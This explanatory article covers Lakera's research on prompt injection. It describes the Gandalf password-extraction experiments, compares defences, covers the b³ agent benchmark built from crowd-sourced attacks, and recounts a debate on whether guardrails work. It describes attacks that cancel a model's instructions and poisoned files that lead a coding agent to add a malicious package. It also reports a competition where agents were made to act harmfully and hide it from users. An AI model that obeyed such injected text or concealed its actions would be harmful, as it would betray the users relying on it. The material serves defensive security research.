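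Their framework, D-SEC, treats attackers and ordinary users as separate groups. Each person has a session, a series of messages in which they see one reply before writing the next. An attacker wins a session by getting one attack through. An ordinary user's session counts as a success only if the defence blocks nothing in it. This gives two measures:

- the attacker failure rate (AFR), the share of attackers who never get through;
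- the session completion rate (SCR), the share of ordinary users who are never blocked.

The developer then tries to make this value as large as possible:

V = (1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usefulness. A bank might choose a low λ for an assistant that can move money and a higher one for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

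### The Gandalf experiment

To study attackers, the team ran a special version of Gandalf, Lakera's password game, from 1 October to 7 November 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players. Each player played against one of three OpenAI models, chosen at random. The model acted as a general chatbot, a chatbot that could discuss only wizards, or a program that summarised text.

The first level had no defence, and the second had a short instruction to keep the password secret. Three stronger defences followed in random order: a filter that looked for certain strings of text, a second call to the same model to check the exchange, and a much longer instruction. The last level combined all three. A fixed order would have made the comparison unfair, because players would have had more practice when they reached the later defences.

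Gandalf has no ordinary users, since everyone who plays it is attacking. The team therefore took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They also wrote 60 harmless prompts that looked suspicious, such as a request for advice on protecting a password. These were the results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot:

| Defence | Attacker sessions that failed | Everyday prompts wrongly blocked | Suspicious-looking prompts wrongly blocked |
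|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Model as checker | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long instruction | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All three | 78% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

Attackers failed less often against the combined defence than against the long instruction, but the combined defence was not weaker. It faced the best attackers, because only players who had already beaten all three separate defences could reach it. Across the three models, only 2.9% of the general chatbot players who reached the combined defence beat it.

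The choice of ordinary users also makes a large difference. The text filter seems tolerable on everyday prompts, but it would be a nuisance on an IT help desk where people constantly ask about passwords.

### Which defences worked, and their cost

The long instruction did best of the three, but Pfister and colleagues warned against ranking the types of defence from these results, because they had put more work into the instruction than into the checker. The instruction also had a drawback that the table does not show and that counting only refusals would not detect. GPT-4's typical answer to an everyday prompt was about 15% shorter than with no defence, and its content changed too.

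The checker was weaker than the team had expected. They attributed this partly to using the same model for the chatbot and the checker, which left both open to the same attacks. Rojas-Carulla had described this weakness to TestGuild. With GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, attackers failed in only 15% of their sessions against the checker.

Giving the model a narrower job made attacks less successful. Players facing GPT-4 beat an average of 1.73 levels when it was a general chatbot, 1.37 when it could discuss only wizards and 1.28 when it summarised text. But the team tested harmless prompts only on the general chatbot, so they did not measure how the restriction would affect ordinary users.

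Combining defences helped because they caught different attacks. The team sent the last prompt from many sessions to all three defences, excluding prompts that the short instruction had stopped. Blocking a prompt whenever any one defence flagged it would stop 87% of these attacks, but would let through only 62% of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts. Blocking only when all three flagged it would let through 99% of those harmless prompts, but stop only 14.5% of the attacks.

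As an illustration, suppose a developer cares equally about security and usefulness, so that λ = 0.5. The two rules then score:

Any alarm: 0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.62 ≈ 0.75

All three alarms: 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.57

The stricter rule scored higher at the lower weight, but at λ = 0.75 it scored 0.68 and the lenient rule 0.78. The two are level when λ is about 0.66. The best rule was between them in strictness, blocking on some combinations of alarms but not others, and scored 0.79 and 0.85 at the same two weights. The team found it by comparing all 256 possible rules for combining three defences. The test included only 60 harmless prompts, so the exact gain is uncertain.

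Another approach was to end a session after several alarms. When the combined defence shut players out after three alarms, it stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every separate defence. Attackers usually need several attempts, and the failed ones set off alarms.

Ordinary users can trigger alarms too. If each message independently has a 1.9% chance of triggering one, fewer than one in 1,000 ten-message sessions will reach three alarms. At 26.3%, about half will. A lockout after three alarms could therefore suit one product but lock out many ordinary users of another.

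The team also compared different kinds of attack. Players choose their methods to suit the level, so a method they save for hard levels can look worse than it is. The researchers adjusted for this using a causal graph in which the defence and the chatbot's role influenced both the choice of method and its success. After the adjustment, attempts to cancel the model's earlier instructions worked about half the time against the summariser and about a fifth of the time against the general chatbot. The summariser stood in for a model facing an indirect prompt injection, where the attacker must first get the model to treat material as a command.

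All of these results come from a game about extracting a password. The authors called for tests in other applications, and especially on agents.

### Testing the models inside agents

An agent is harder to test than a chatbot because it may search for documents, call several tools and query its model many times before it finishes a task, and a failure could start at any of these steps. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) isolated the model from the rest of the agent. Rojas-Carulla was the fourth of seven authors, two of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute.

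Their method treats a model as having no memory between calls, so everything it needs for the next step is in the text it receives. The researchers can therefore freeze an agent at one step, insert an attack into that text and score the model's response, without building the rest of the agent. They called this frozen step a "threat snapshot". In one example, a coding assistant is about to read a file that an attacker has altered, and the test is whether it then adds a malicious package to the user's program.

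They built snapshots of ten applications, each with three levels of protection, and turned them into a new Gandalf game called Agent Breaker. In a closed trial, 947 users produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful ones against the seven models used in the game and kept the 210 strongest. These averaged 0.56 on a scale where 1 means the attacker fully achieved the goal. The remaining attacks, which the team released publicly, averaged 0.18, so a test built from ordinary attacks would have made the models look much safer.

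The resulting benchmark, b³, ran each model through 3,150 trials. The team tested 34 models and found that:

- letting a model reason before answering usually made it more secure, except for the smallest models;
- larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones from the same family;
- newer and more capable models tended to be safer, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th;
- models with private weights, the numbers learned in training, generally did better than those with public weights.

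The team acknowledged that the first finding contradicted a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues. The last finding rests on a partly unfair comparison, because companies that keep their weights private often add filters, while the team tested the models with public weights without any. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, ranked first at every level of protection. The ranking covers models available in 2025, so the general patterns are likely to hold longer than the order of particular models.

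Bazinska and colleagues did not measure how useful the models were or how likely an agent was to pick up a poisoned document. They also left out external defences, which can matter more than the choice of model. *SecureGARD* (2026) tested five models in an agent whose actions had to pass a fixed set of rules. No attack succeeded with any of the models, but the share of legitimate tasks they completed ranged from under a quarter to more than two-thirds. The test used the same attacks for every model, so it does not show how well the rules would work against attackers who adapt.

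People who adapt their attacks can still defeat models' defenses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models acting as agents. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Of the 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

### The dispute over guardrails

Pfister and colleagues had used Sander Schulhoff's earlier work on crowd-sourced attacks to classify Gandalf prompts. Schulhoff thought companies were buying the wrong protection, and in the 2025 Lenny's Podcast episode *Why securing AI is harder than anyone expected and guardrails are failing*, he said that guardrails do not work. He believed that anyone determined enough to trick GPT-5 would get past them, and that vendors who claimed to stop everything were talking nonsense. He did not think anyone could patch a model with the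 near certainty a programmer has after fixing an ordinary bug.

Schulhoff was also sceptical of automated red teaming, which many security firms sell alongside guardrails. According to *Sander Schulhoff on AI Security and Guardrails*, a summary of his case, these tools always produce alarming results because every system built on current language models can be broken. A security chief sees the results and buys a guardrail, which makes the system almost no harder for a motivated attacker to break.

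Pfister and colleagues at Lakera agreed that no existing defence was perfect, and some players beat even their strongest combination. But their data do not support the claim that defences add almost no difficulty. Against GPT-4 as a general chatbot, successful players needed an average of 4.7 attempts to beat the short instruction, 33.9 to beat the long one and 86.6 to beat the combined defence. Few players beat the combined defence, so the last figure is rough. The team tested defences it had built for a game, not Lakera Guard.

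In announcing the purchase, Check Point (2025) reported a detection rate above 98% for the commercial product, with false alarms below 0.5%. These are the buyer's own figures, and even if they are right, they do not settle the dispute. If a filter misses 2% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, which is close to Schulhoff's point. If the system shuts that person out after three alarms, the chance falls to about 6%. That protection disappears if the attacker can keep opening new accounts, and it does little against an injection placed in a document, where there may be no suspicious user to shut out.

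Schulhoff and Rojas-Carulla agree more on how to secure agents. In *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, another summary of Schulhoff's views, he advised companies to check first whether their system could take actions or reach sensitive data. A simple chatbot that can do neither carries limited risk. For agents, he recommended conventional security and strict permissions, as Rojas-Carulla had done. They differ on whether a filter is also worth adding. The Gandalf results support adding one where repeated failures have consequences, but they do not justify giving an agent permissions it does not need and relying on a filter to prevent misuse.

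### Under Check Point

Check Point announced its agreement to buy Lakera on 16 September 2025 and expected to complete the deal in the last quarter of the year. The announcement gave no price, but NAND Research's *Check Point to Acquire Lakera for End-to-End AI Security* put it at $300 million, ten times the total funding Lakera had announced by July 2024.

Check Point already sold protection for networks, cloud systems and office computers, and wanted Lakera's technology to protect language models and agents. It planned to build a global AI security centre around the company. Harme (2025) reported in *Check Point acquires Lakera to create AI security centre in Zurich* that the centre would be in Zurich. Haber, then Lakera's chief executive, said the sale would let the founders expand their work worldwide.

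The research group continued under the Lakera name. Lakera's website lists six researchers, including Pfister and Julia Bazinska, the first author of the agent study, with Rojas-Carulla as Head of Research. *Breaking Agent Backbones* lists Pfister's affiliation as Lakera but gives a Check Point email address for him. In 2026 Check Point launched the AI Defense Plane, a set of tools for controlling how companies use AI. Its protection for applications and agents builds on Lakera and Cyata, another company Check Point acquired, according to *Check Point Launches AI Defense Plane to Secure the Agentic Enterprise*.

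In his new post, Rojas-Carulla spoke mainly about attacks on agents. He told eSecurity Planet, in *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026*, that indirect attacks were succeeding "with fewer attempts and broader impact" than direct ones. He urged companies to reconsider which sources their agents trust before deploying more agents. The evidence came from 30 days of activity among Guard's customers and players of Agent Breaker, a period Lakera described as narrow. Players choose their targets for fun and customers have already bought protection, so their activity cannot show how common such attacks are elsewhere. But the finding fits his earlier warning that companies paid too little attention to indirect attacks.
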